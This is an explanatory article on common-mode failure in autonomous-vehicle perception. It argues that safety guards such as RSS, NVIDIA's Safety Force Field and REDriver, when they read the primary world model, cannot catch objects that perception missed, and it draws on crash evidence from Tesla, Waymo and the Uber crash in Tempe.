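# Common-mode failure in AI perception: why a safety system that shares the primary world model cannot catch missed objects

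## World models, guards and common-mode failure

Common-mode failure happens when two or more components fail together, in the same way and from a shared cause, so that one cannot cover for the other. Engineers of self-driving cars run into it when they add a second system to check the driving system and keep its mistakes from causing accidents. The two systems often use the same internal picture of the road, which machine-learned software builds from cameras and other sensors, so both miss any object that the picture leaves out.

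Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe this problem and most of the known remedies in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They hold AI to the standards of proof usual in dependability engineering, the discipline behind flight-control computers and nuclear shutdown systems.

### Perception, action and the model between them

An autonomous vehicle's software has two parts, perception and action. Perception turns sensor output into a description of the surroundings. Action uses that description to choose a manoeuvre and carries it out through the steering, throttle and brakes. The sensors are mostly cameras, radar (which measures the distance and speed of whatever reflects its radio waves) and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses and produces a 3D point cloud).

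*Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) outlines a typical process for turning camera images into a description of a car's surroundings. Each image goes to an object detector and a localizer at the same time. The detector, usually a neural network trained on a vast number of labelled pictures, identifies vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signals, while the localizer determines where the car is. A tracker then links each detected object to its earlier positions and predicts its path. Finally, a fusion program combines these results with data from the other sensors in one set of coordinates.

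The result is the world model, the system's internal record of its surroundings. It resembles an annotated map and may consist of several smaller records. One is usually a list of nearby objects, with each one's position, size, velocity, type and likely intention. Another may be an occupancy grid, which divides the ground into squares and records the probability that each is occupied, but not what occupies it. A third may hold the traffic lanes.

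Planning also requires knowledge of how things move. The record may show a cyclist twenty metres ahead moving at five metres per second, but the car needs this further knowledge to work out that she could swerve, or how far it will travel before it stops on a wet road. Bloomfield and Rushby call the record the local model and the knowledge of how things behave the domain model, and they use "world model" for both together. Other writers on automated driving use "world model" for the record alone, which is the useful sense for discussing missed objects. The two parts also go wrong differently. A programmer can write down the physics of braking and have colleagues check it, but nobody can write down beforehand what will be in a given street at a given time.

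Jha and colleagues require a world model to be accurate enough that any action that is safe according to the model, M, should also be safe when the vehicle carries it out in the world, W, though the reverse need not hold. They call a model that meets this condition "safely approximate". A model that draws too large a box around a parked van may rule out manoeuvres that would have been fine, but this does not harm safety. A model that omits the van is dangerous because it may treat driving into the van as safe.

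### Why test driving cannot settle the question

It is hard to show that perception is good enough by driving the car and counting failures, because the failures have to be so rare. In commercial aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must be so unlikely that nobody expects it in the whole operational life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each, which leads to a limit of roughly one failure in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

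If the target for self-driving cars is a hundred or a thousand times better than human drivers, they need to be about as safe as aircraft, or safer. A tenfold improvement would require less. The fatal accident rate in the United States is a little over 10 per billion miles, so a car ten times safer would have about one per billion miles. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is three per hundred million hours, which Bloomfield and Rushby round to 10⁻⁷ per hour. But they doubt that the public would accept a tenfold improvement. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, compared with about 3,200 now.

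If a system has run for *n* hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is about one half. This follows from assuming that failures occur at random at a constant rate λ per hour, and that the tester initially treats every value of λ as equally likely. The chance of *n* hours without failure is e^(−λn). If the tester weights each λ by this probability, the average chance of surviving a further *m* hours is *n*/(*n* + *m*), which is one half when *m* equals *n*. An even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion hours of testing without failure, which would take one car around 115,000 years, or a thousand cars running day and night more than a century. For 95 per cent confidence, the tester would need nineteen hours of testing without failure for every future hour.

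Kalra and Paddock reached a similar conclusion in *Driving to Safety*. They calculated that demonstrating a car's reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, or tens to hundreds of years for the test fleets of the time. Larger fleets would finish sooner, but the results would still rest on the assumption that the future will resemble the test, which new software or a new city puts in doubt.

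Aircraft software does reach these levels, because testing is the smaller part of the case for its safety. Engineers also examine the design until they have good reason to think that it contains few faults or none. Bloomfield and Rushby show that if the engineers are 95 per cent sure that no faults remain, *n* hours without failure support a prediction of about another 10*n*. A new aircraft type needs perhaps 10⁵ safe hours in its first year, when few are flying, so 10⁴ hours of testing are enough to begin with. Experience in service then supports the prediction for each following year.

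Machine-learned perception lacks this advantage. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists the reasons. The network learns from examples, so there is no proper specification to check it against, and engineers cannot trace how it reaches an output. The range of possible images is too large to validate. The network's confidence scores are a poor guide because a wrong answer can still get a high score. Researchers have also made a network's answer change drastically by altering images in ways that a person would not notice. Jha and colleagues take these "adversarial examples" to mean that changing a few pixels may be enough to turn any right answer into a wrong one, with or without an attacker.

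### Guards

If nobody can show in advance that the driving software is safe in all circumstances, the next best option is to check it while it drives. A guard is a component that checks the actions planned by the primary system (the perception and planning software that normally drives) and overrides them when they look dangerous. Guards are also called monitors, checkers or safety layers.

Guards are attractive because checking a plan is much easier than making one. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot in a factory that must not hit anyone. Its guard compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle on a laser scanner. The same calculation works for a car. At 15 metres per second, with half a second's delay and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car travels 7.5 metres before the brakes take effect and 18.75 metres after, so it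 should brake for any obstacle within about 26 metres in its path. A few lines of ordinary code can do this, and engineers can verify them by conventional methods. Such a guard can be assured, meaning that evidence and argument justify a stated bound on its failure rate. The safety of the whole system then depends much less on the machine-learned part. An unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace is an even clearer case, because a conventional navigation system can tell where the aircraft is and a conventional guidance system can turn it back.

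Both examples are easy because the guard needs so little information. The factory robot can stop for anything. But a car that braked hard for every laser return would be nearly unusable, and simple range readings don't distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, for which the car may only need to slow slightly. So a guard for a car needs some model of the surroundings, and the designer has to decide where that model comes from.

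Jha and colleagues distinguish two answers. One is an independent guard, which does its own sensing and decides whether to step in largely without reference to the primary system. Automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warning, already found in many human-driven cars, work this way, using very crude models built almost directly from radar and other sensor data. An independent guard can also check that the car is still within the conditions it was designed for, such as a freeway in daylight. Because these tasks are narrow, conventional software can plausibly handle them, including the sensing, and the guard can then be assured.

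Such a guard is limited because it has no access to the car's plan. Jha and colleagues imagine a car that moves over to give a cyclist plenty of room. A lane-keeping function acting as the guard detects only that the car is drifting out of its lane, and steers it back towards the cyclist. Guards of this kind also act in the last second or so, when hard braking may be the only option left.

An integrated guard evaluates the primary system's plan several steps ahead, so it can intervene early and gently. It may apply rules such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, under which the car's own actions must not cause an accident whatever other vehicles do. Conventional software can check such rules, but it needs a world model nearly as rich as the primary system's. If the guard also builds that model with conventional software, it will probably be less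 accurate than the primary system and raise false alarms, since the primary system would not need machine learning if conventional software were as accurate. Using machine learning to build the model makes the guard as hard to assure as the primary system.

Jha and colleagues endorse independent guards for last-second protection but prefer integrated ones for the overall safety case. They would let the integrated guard use the primary system's model, or a variant built from much the same sensors and software, and focus on making that model accurate. They argue, partly on economic grounds, that a second perception system would be expensive and probably worse than the first, because it would get less development and testing. This is a reasonable guess about how companies spend money, but they offer no data for it and describe their paper as purely conceptual. An integrated guard of this kind,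 however, also misses whatever the primary perception misses.

### Redundancy and diversity

Redundancy means having more than one component able to do a job, so that the job still gets done when one of them fails. For example, someone who can't risk losing a day's work might keep the same files on two computers, so that they can use one if the other's disk fails. But if both computers share a power supply, both will shut down when it fails, and so would a third computer on the same supply.

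This is a common-mode failure. Electropedia, the standard vocabulary of electrical engineering, defines the term in its entry *common mode failure* (2014) as the failure of two or more systems or components "in the same manner or mode due to a single event or cause". A battery for the second computer would address a power failure but not a bug in the operating system that both machines run, because both copies contain the same flaws.

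Engineers usually address common-mode failure through diversity, building components differently so that they are less likely to fail together. In a vehicle, these components are channels, each a complete path from sensors to a judgement about the surroundings or the safe action. Channels can differ in their sensors, their algorithms, their training data and the teams that built them. According to *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024), BMW's automated driving system has three channels, and diverse channels in general avoid reusing hardware, software, algorithms "or, possibly, sensors". The "possibly" matters for perception because channels that share sensors can miss the same object. Diversity is also weaker than independence, which requires that one channel's failure leave the probability of another's unchanged.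 Engineers can multiply two channels' failure rates to find how often both fail only if the channels are independent.

### Failure with nothing broken

The shared cause can be a broken part, such as the power supply. Much of automotive safety engineering deals with causes of this kind. The standard ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a flipped bit in memory or a program that locks up, and engineers can defend against these well with error-correcting codes, watchdog timers and duplicate hardware.

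Perception can miss a pedestrian even when every part is working. The camera delivers a sharp image and the processor runs the network as written, but the output contains no pedestrian. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), covers hazards from what it terms functional insufficiencies and expressly excludes the faults covered by ISO 26262. ISO (2022) recognises insufficiencies in the specification, such as a rare road sign missing from the list of signs the system has to handle, and limits on technical performance, such as the range of a sensor. Either can have no effect for years until some feature of the situation, called the triggering condition, activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway.

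These failures seem to be more common than faults, at least in test vehicles. Fu and colleagues reviewed company reports to the state of more than 2,500 disengagements of automated driving in California in 2021, and found that insufficiencies accounted for five times as many as faults did. They also watched about ten hours of public road-test video from nine makes of system, comparing the street with the car's display. They counted 71 driving scenarios with an insufficiency in the system's output and judged that 62 of them could have ended in a collision or a hazardous situation if the driver had not taken over or if other road users had behaved differently. A missed object is one of the 16 types in their classification. The figures are rough, because public videos are not a random sample of driving and Fu and colleagues describe the company reports as often ambiguous, but a fivefold gap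 leaves some room for error.

ISO also distinguishes an insufficiency that leads directly to dangerous behaviour from one that does so only in combination with insufficiencies elsewhere in the system. A designer who adds a guard aims to turn the first kind into the second, so that a pedestrian is harmed only if the primary system and the guard both fail. Duplicating hardware doesn't achieve this, because two identical cameras feeding two identical networks can both miss the same pedestrian against a low sun while every self-test on the car passes.

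## Why a guard that reads the same world model cannot catch a missed object

A pedestrian is standing in the lane ahead of a self-driving car. Perception has missed her, so the world model M shows an empty lane, and the planner plans to continue at 15 metres per second. An integrated guard that checks this plan against the same M will approve it. Better rules or code in the guard would not change this, because the pedestrian is missing from the data it receives.

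### The argument step by step

The guard's verdict depends only on M and the plan. The planner computes the plan from M, so the plan adds no information about the road.

Because perception missed the pedestrian, it produces the same M as it would if she were not there, and the same M leads to the same plan. The guard therefore gets identical inputs in both cases and must give the same verdict. It can stop the car from hitting her only if it would also stop the car when the road is empty.

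A guard that sometimes brakes at random does no better. If it braked in 1% of such cases, it would save 1% of the missed pedestrians and also brake on 1% of the empty roads. A designer can change how often the guard brakes on roads that look alike in M, but it will brake just as often on the empty ones as on those with a pedestrian.

The form of the rules also prevents the guard from catching a missed object. Safety rules for driving mostly amount to "every object in M is at a safe distance". This is true when M is empty, just as "every elephant in the car park is asleep" is true of a car park without elephants. Logicians call this vacuous truth. If M contains other objects, the guard checks those, but it never checks the distance to the missed pedestrian, because the rule covers only objects in M.

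A guard can establish with great confidence that a plan is safe according to the world model M. The case for safety also depends on M being "safely approximate", as Jha and colleagues require, and a guard cannot establish that. A model that omits an object in the car's path is not safely approximate. *Model-Centered Assurance for Safe Autonomy* (Rushby, 2021) is a set of slides based on Rushby's work with Jha and Shankar. In it, he recommends such checkers as protection against flawed planning but describes them as "utterly dependent" on the model.

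### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known set of rules for a guard of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at Mobileye and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS forbids a car to cause accidents and requires it to make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. It doesn't require the car to avoid every accident, because a car surrounded by others on a busy highway can do nothing if another driver decides to hit it.

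Its rules are ones that most drivers would accept, such as not hitting the car in front, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is poor. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn each of them into mathematics. For the car in front, they calculate the smallest gap that is still enough in the worst case. The vehicle ahead suddenly brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The car behind takes a moment to react, and may even be speeding up during that moment, before it brakes. The minimum distance is

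d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v is the car's speed, ρ its reaction time, a its greatest acceleration during that time, and b the braking that it can be relied on to apply afterwards. The speed of the vehicle ahead is u, and B is the hardest braking that the car has to expect from it. The first two terms give the distance covered before the brakes act, the third gives the braking distance, and the last subtracts the distance that the vehicle ahead needs to stop.

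Suppose the object ahead is a broken-down van, so u is zero. The car is travelling at 15 metres per second, reacts in half a second, may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared in that time, and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. While reacting, it covers 7.5 metres at its original speed and another 0.25 metres from the acceleration. It is then moving at 16 metres per second and needs 25.6 metres to stop, for a total of 33.35 metres. If the van were moving at 15 metres per second and could brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared, the last term would subtract 14 metres, leaving a minimum distance of about 19 metres.

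When the gap falls below the minimum, the car must make what RSS calls the proper response. It may keep accelerating within the limit during its reaction time, but must then brake at 5 metres per second squared or more until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the vehicle in front, provided that vehicle brakes no harder than B and doesn't reverse. They keep the computation small by having the car consider each other road user separately, calculate a limit on its own acceleration for each, and obey the strictest limit.

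If the van is missing from M, the guard finds no object in the lane. It has no u to put into the formula and no gap to compare with 33.35 metres. It also sets no limit on acceleration, because it takes the strictest of the limits calculated for each object, and here there are none. The car passes the point where it should have started to respond and hits the van 2.2 seconds later, still at 15 metres per second. The guard's code has worked correctly, and its log contains no violation.

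None of this refutes the proof, which concerns vehicles that the car responds to. Mobileye's *Vision Zero* (2019) describes the original purpose of RSS as a "safety seal" for decision-making, and decision-making begins once M exists. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), which examines how RSS handles slopes, ice and other road conditions, states explicitly that an engineer using RSS as a check needs correct measurements for the equations as well as the right physics.

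### The Safety Force Field and REDriver

The chipmaker NVIDIA has a similar system. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes it as meant to monitor a vehicle's surroundings and protect its occupants from collisions. Its guarantee resembles that of RSS. The car can't ensure safety whatever others do, but it can ensure that it doesn't contribute to an unsafe situation, and if every road user did the same there would be no collisions. Mobileye complained in *Innovation Requires Originality* that reading NVIDIA's white paper felt like "looking in the mirror". Both systems calculate whether a planned movement is safe among the road users that perception has detected.

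*REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) checks a car's plan against whole traffic laws, not just for collisions. The program runs between the planner and the controls of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. It combines the planned path with Apollo's predictions about other road users. For each moment in the next few seconds, it works out the facts the law depends on, such as the car's speed, the colour of the traffic light and whether a pedestrian with priority is within 20 metres. It then calculates how close the plan comes to breaking the law. If the margin is below a chosen threshold, it makes a small change to the plan, usually to a single value such as the speed at one moment.

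Sun and colleagues tested REDriver in a simulator on scenarios in which Apollo tended to break Chinese traffic law. At one junction, Apollo obeyed the law in 40 of 100 runs on its own and in 99 of 100 with REDriver at its best settings. The checks took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average, so a moving car can almost certainly run a rich set of rules.

But when M is missing an object, rules like these can make the car less safe. Chinese law allows a car to turn right at a red light if it doesn't hinder others. In the formal version, a car waiting at the line to turn right must be moving faster than 0.5 metres per second within two seconds, unless there is a vehicle or pedestrian with priority within 20 metres. The rule treats "M contains no pedestrian" as "there is no pedestrian", which database theorists call the closed-world assumption. So if a pedestrian is crossing and M doesn't contain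 her, a car that stays where it is breaks the rule, and REDriver is designed to get it moving. Much of REDriver's success at the junctions came from this kind of intervention, making Apollo drive on when it had waited needlessly at a green light. Apollo can still issue a separate stop command, which overrides REDriver's changes, but something has to trigger that command. Sun and colleagues state that they assume accurate sensor data.

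Bloomfield and Rushby criticise all three systems on this ground. They argue that each considers only actions and relies on the primary system's own model, so a pedestrian whom perception misses is protected only by whatever emergency backup the car has. They conclude that engineers may be able to verify such a guard, by showing that it applies its rules correctly to M, but can't assure it, because nobody has established that M is right.

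The criticism applies fully to REDriver but is slightly unfair to RSS, which does not specify where the world model comes from. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want every object to be detectable by at least two independent sensing subsystems, and Mobileye's design runs RSS over two world models. In that design, though, the second set of sensors catches the pedestrian the first set missed, and RSS only determines how the car responds to her. A company that adopted the RSS rules without a second set of sensors would get no protection against missed objects.

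A guard that shares the primary world model is still worth having, because planners make mistakes too. In an invented example of a million difficult situations, perception misses an important object 100 times, and the planner chooses a dangerous action despite a correct model 1,000 times. Without a guard, that makes 1,100 failures. A guard that catches 999 of every 1,000 bad plans reduces them to 101. Even a perfect guard would leave the 100 failures caused by missed objects. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore see a use for such a guard in front of an assured emergency backup, where it reduces how often the backup has to step in.

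### Why margins cover errors but not absence

This assumes the pedestrian is missing from M altogether. Perception also makes many smaller errors, and guards can handle most of those by leaving a margin.

If perception may misjudge distances by up to 10 per cent, the guard can treat every gap as 10 per cent shorter than it appears. It then responds to the broken-down van at a measured distance of 37 metres instead of 33, about a quarter of a second earlier. The guard can also allow for errors in speed. If a vehicle ahead is travelling at 10 metres per second and perception puts it at 12, the formula gives a distance 2.75 metres too short, again taking the vehicle's hardest braking as 8 metres per second squared, and the guard can add that much. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, describes RSS as adding distance in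 this way in case the sensors are slightly off. He also says that when an object's label keeps changing, the guard can assume the worst reasonable behaviour for anything the object might be. NVIDIA likewise describes margins in the Safety Force Field for reaction time and for delays and imperfections in other parts of the car's software.

Some measurement errors need much larger margins. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a car travelling at 30 metres per second with a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. An error of 5 metres in the vehicle's position is less than 3.5 per cent of the distance, but if the error is sideways, it can move the vehicle from the car's own lane to the side of the road. The car must start braking at 3 metres per second squared or more if the vehicle is in its lane, but needn't brake hard if the vehicle is at the side of the road. A guard could allow for this error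 by treating every distant vehicle as 5 metres wider on each side, but the car would then brake for many vehicles parked on the hard shoulder.

That margin would hamper driving, but it is at least possible, because M contains a vehicle to put it around. A missed object has no measured position to adjust. If we treat it as an object that perception has placed infinitely far away, only an infinite margin would cover it. Greater caution about the objects in M doesn't protect a pedestrian who isn't in M either, and it can make driving worse. When Sun and colleagues raised REDriver's threshold from 0.9 to 1.0 at one junction, the guard altered over 42 per cent of planned paths, up from under 4 per cent, and the number of lawful runs fell from 96 in 100 to 35.

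Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also treat missed objects separately. They list four kinds of sensing error: missed objects, ghost objects, inaccurate measurements, and mistakes about meaning, such as the colour of a traffic light. They analyse in detail how inaccurate measurements affect the quality of driving decisions, but they include missed objects that matter in δ, the small probability that they allow for the sensing system to fail outright. That sets a limit on how often perception may miss something but gives the guard no way to respond when it does. Weast also regards missed objects as the main safety concern, since an unnecessary stop should do no harm as long as the drivers behind keep their distance.

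Not every miss is dangerous. Weast points out that failing to detect something 50 metres off the side of the road changes nothing that the car should do, and he doubts that one missed frame in sixty should count as a failure. In the example, a delay of a tenth of a second uses up 1.5 of the car's 33 metres. But if the van appears in M only when it is 20 metres away, the car travels 7.5 metres before it brakes, even without speeding up, and hits the van at 10 metres per second. A miss is dangerous when an object in the car's path stays out of M until the car no longer has room to stop.

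### Models that record more than objects

The argument also assumes that the two roads produce exactly the same M. They do if M is only a list of detected objects. But if the designer has M record more, a pedestrian who is not on the list may still change M.

Such traces can help the guard only to a limited extent. Because sensors are noisy, each road can produce many different models, each with some probability. The total variation distance between the two roads is the largest difference between their probabilities of producing a model from the same set. A guard without randomness stops for one set of models and proceeds for the rest, so its chance of stopping for the pedestrian can exceed its chance of stopping on the empty road by at most this distance. Random stopping doesn't raise the limit. If the distance is 0.01 and the company will accept a false stop on one empty road in 10,000,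 the guard can stop for at most 1.01 per cent of the pedestrians. If the distance is zero, the two chances are equal, as in the original argument. An addition to M therefore helps the guard only if it makes the dangerous road look different from the safe one.

One such addition is a record of which parts of the road are unknown. The guard can then require every place within stopping distance to be confirmed free, instead of requiring every object to be far enough away. An empty list of objects automatically passes the object rule, but the new rule always has some road to check. Suppose that fog leaves everything beyond 10 metres unknown. If the guard treats the edge of the fog as a stationary obstacle, the RSS formula with the earlier values allows a speed of about 6.9 metres per second, or 25 kilometres per hour. The car then won't drive at speed into a pedestrian in the fog, even though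 perception hasn't detected her.

This works only if perception leaves her position marked as unknown. If the software marks a place as free whenever the object detector reports nothing there, the record omits the pedestrian just as the old list did. If it requires a laser pulse to have passed through the place unobstructed, the record contains evidence that didn't come through the detector. The guard could then catch the missed pedestrian, but only because it has a partly separate channel, a case covered later with occupancy grids.

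Another option is to keep doubtful objects in M, each with a probability that it exists. Object detectors commonly produce many candidates and discard those with low scores, so a missed pedestrian may have been a candidate until the last step. A guard that can read the discarded candidates could slow the car for her, but it would also cause false alarms. Even if exactly 1 per cent of the candidates with a probability of 1 per cent were pedestrians, stopping for all of them would mean 99 needless stops for each real person. In practice a network's scores will be less accurate than that. And if the network never proposed a candidate where she is standing, the guard will miss her too.

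### Hypothetical objects

RSS accounts for some objects the car hasn't detected. Where a building, fence or parked car blocks the view, the car must assume that something may be hidden there and drive accordingly.

A car that had to allow for every possible hidden vehicle could hardly drive in normal traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a car waiting to join a main road, with a building blocking its view. A hidden vehicle at any distance could be going fast enough to make joining the road dangerous, so the waiting car could never pull out. On a highway, a car travelling at 30 metres per second would have to allow for a stopped vehicle hidden in front of the one it is following. Even if it braked at 10 metres per second squared with no reaction time, it would need a gap of 45 metres, or one and a half seconds, and highway traffic often keeps less.

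They therefore let the car ignore situations they define as unreasonable. The car may assume that hidden road users keep within set speeds, which depend on the place and on who has priority, and that the vehicle ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. It may also assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car won't cut in front of the moving car. Who is protected therefore depends on these limits. The guarantee doesn't cover a child who runs out faster than the limit, although the car must still brake or swerve once it can see the child.

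These hypothetical objects are an exception to the argument, because they make the guard respond to something that perception never detected. But they depend on M recording that part of the scene is hidden. RSS defines an object's exposure time as the first moment when nothing blocks the line between it and the car, and treats the object as observed from then on. Its proof that no collisions occur if everyone follows the rules relies on this. The proof assumes that when two road users fail to respond to each other, a third must be between them. A pedestrian in plain view whom the software has missed doesn't fit this assumption. Her exposure time has passed, so RSS treats her as observed, and there is no hidden area where the guard could place a hypothetical pedestrian.

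Rushby would put possible hidden objects into the world model. If a truck is blocking the view and a car could be behind it, the system adds a ghost car with a low probability. He accepts that fewer actions will then count as safe. If a car does emerge, the system only has to raise the ghost's probability. But if the system infers hidden areas from the objects in the model and has missed the truck too, it won't add a ghost car behind it.

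Bloomfield and Rushby describe a stronger case, in which the missed object is in plain view. A self-driving car has been tracking a vehicle ahead, and the vehicle suddenly disappears from M. Vehicles don't vanish, so the system looks for an explanation. One is that perception missed another vehicle moving in between, such as a white truck against pale clouds. The system adds this hypothetical truck to M, directs perception to look for it, and can change lanes as a precaution. The example comes from a Tesla crash in Taiwan in June 2020. Here the two roads do produce different models, because on the empty road the vehicle ahead would still be in M.

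The system can infer the truck's presence only because the truck blocks the view of something the car was already tracking. A truck lying across an otherwise empty road would hide nothing in M, so the system would have no sign of it. More generally, a system can treat a mismatch between what M predicts and what perception reports as a warning, but a consistent blind spot produces no mismatch. In Rushby's example, a system that cannot detect red cars predicts none and perception reports none, so it gets no warning before it collides with one.

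## How objects go missing: evidence from road crashes

An automated driving system can miss a pedestrian at any of four stages before planning. The sensors may not pick her up. If they do, the software may still fail to detect her. It may also detect her but fail to link the detections into a track, which is used to estimate her speed and direction. Finally, it may track her but classify her as no collision risk.

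If the sensors or the detector miss a person, the world model M does not include her, and a guard that reads M can do nothing. M still contains something where she is standing if the failure is in tracking or judgement, and a guard may be able to use that. Crash investigations and recall notices include examples of each kind of failure, but few are detailed enough to show exactly which stage failed.

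### Glare, dust and snow

The simplest way for a perception system to miss an object is for something to cover the camera lens. According to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026), Tesla updated a feature for moving a car remotely, partly to reduce errors caused by snow or condensation on the cameras. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, then closed its inquiry into the feature.

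A larger inquiry concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's camera-only driver-assistance system, which drives the car while a human supervises. In mid-2021 Tesla began to phase out radar and introduced "degradation detection", software meant to recognise when the cameras have a poor view and warn the driver. NHTSA opened the inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that in one of them a Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian.

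By March 2026 NHTSA had counted nine FSD crashes in reduced visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes cars that failed to recognise common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". The lead vehicle could have been lost at different stages. Glare may have kept it out of the image altogether, or the software may have detected it and then lost it.

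A guard on FSD's world model could have reacted to a vehicle that vanished from M, but not to one that never entered it. Working degradation detection would help in both cases, because M could then record the road ahead as unknown. But the software has to detect degradation from the same camera images, so the glare that hides a vehicle can also disrupt the check for glare. Tesla began work on improved degradation detection in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla's analysis concluded that the improvement might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

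NHTSA has not yet decided whether FSD has a defect. In March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually precedes a recall, and extended it to about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA (2026) also added six recent incidents. In July its investigators sent Tesla a long list of questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In one, they requested everything related to an internal Tesla document entitled "Radar Saves Us", which they consider relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. The letter doesn't disclose what the document contains. NHTSA extended the deadline for eight of the questions, including that one, to 23 September (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, published after a crash in mid-October, lists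 no step in the inquiry after the March upgrade.

### In plain view but undetected

In daylight on 1 June 2020, a Tesla Model 3 drove into the roof of a white truck lying on its side across a motorway in Taiwan. The driver told police that he had been using Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, and that he braked too late. Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a white truck against pale clouds comes from this crash. Nothing stood between the car and the truck, so the cameras almost certainly recorded it, and Model 3s of that time also had a forward radar. Most likely, the software received a signal from the truck but didn't report an obstacle. This is an inference made without the car's internal data. If it is right, a guard reading the same list of objects would have approved the car's speed until the truck was added to the list.

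Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had trouble with much smaller obstacles. In May 2025 it recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles because they could hit chains, gates and similar barriers across the road. It had already fixed the fault in a November 2024 update. NHTSA had been investigating Waymo's collisions with objects that a competent driver could see and avoid.

Chains are hard for sensors to pick up and for detectors to recognise. If a lidar's beams are 0.4 degrees apart vertically, they are 14 centimetres apart at 20 metres, so a chain hanging across a driveway can fall between them. A camera may record the chain as a line a few pixels thick, which the detector must distinguish from a crack or a shadow. A closed gate is easier to sense, but a map may show the road behind it as open. A guard that relied on Waymo's world model could have helped only if that model contained the barrier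 and a later step discarded it.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own driving system, one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. No part of the driving system, including its sensors, reported a failure during the trip.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's recorded data from Uber. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash. The car was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 44 miles per hour, and Herzberg was crossing from its left.

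| Seconds before impact | Classification | Tracking history | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | First detection | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | None | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Dropped | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Available | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Dropped at each change | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
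| 2.6 | Bicycle | Dropped | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Available | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Dropped | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Dropped | In the car's lane |

The radar detected Herzberg when the car was still nearly 110 metres away, and the system continued to follow something at her position until the crash. The forward camera's recording shows her only in the last two seconds. The sensors worked, but the system failed to combine their detections into one person walking steadily across the road.

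Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. The software assigned vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other", so it treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded that object's earlier positions.

This combination hid Herzberg's movement towards the Volvo's lane, even though the recorded positions, taken together, showed it. After each change of class, the software had only one position for her, which is not enough to calculate a speed, and it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a class lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a car or a cyclist would. Under both predictions, she would stay out of the Volvo's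 way.

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. NTSB investigators found that its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians there, even when it recognised them. It could still have predicted from her speed that she would cross if it had classified her as a pedestrian and kept that classification.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified her as an unknown stationary object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer round her to the right. By 1.2 seconds she was fully in the car's path and the manoeuvre was no longer possible. Avoiding her now required more braking than Uber allowed. The system could decelerate at no more than 7 metres per second squared and could increase its braking only gradually. To avoid violent braking for false alarms, Uber had also programmed it to wait one second in such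 an emergency while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over.

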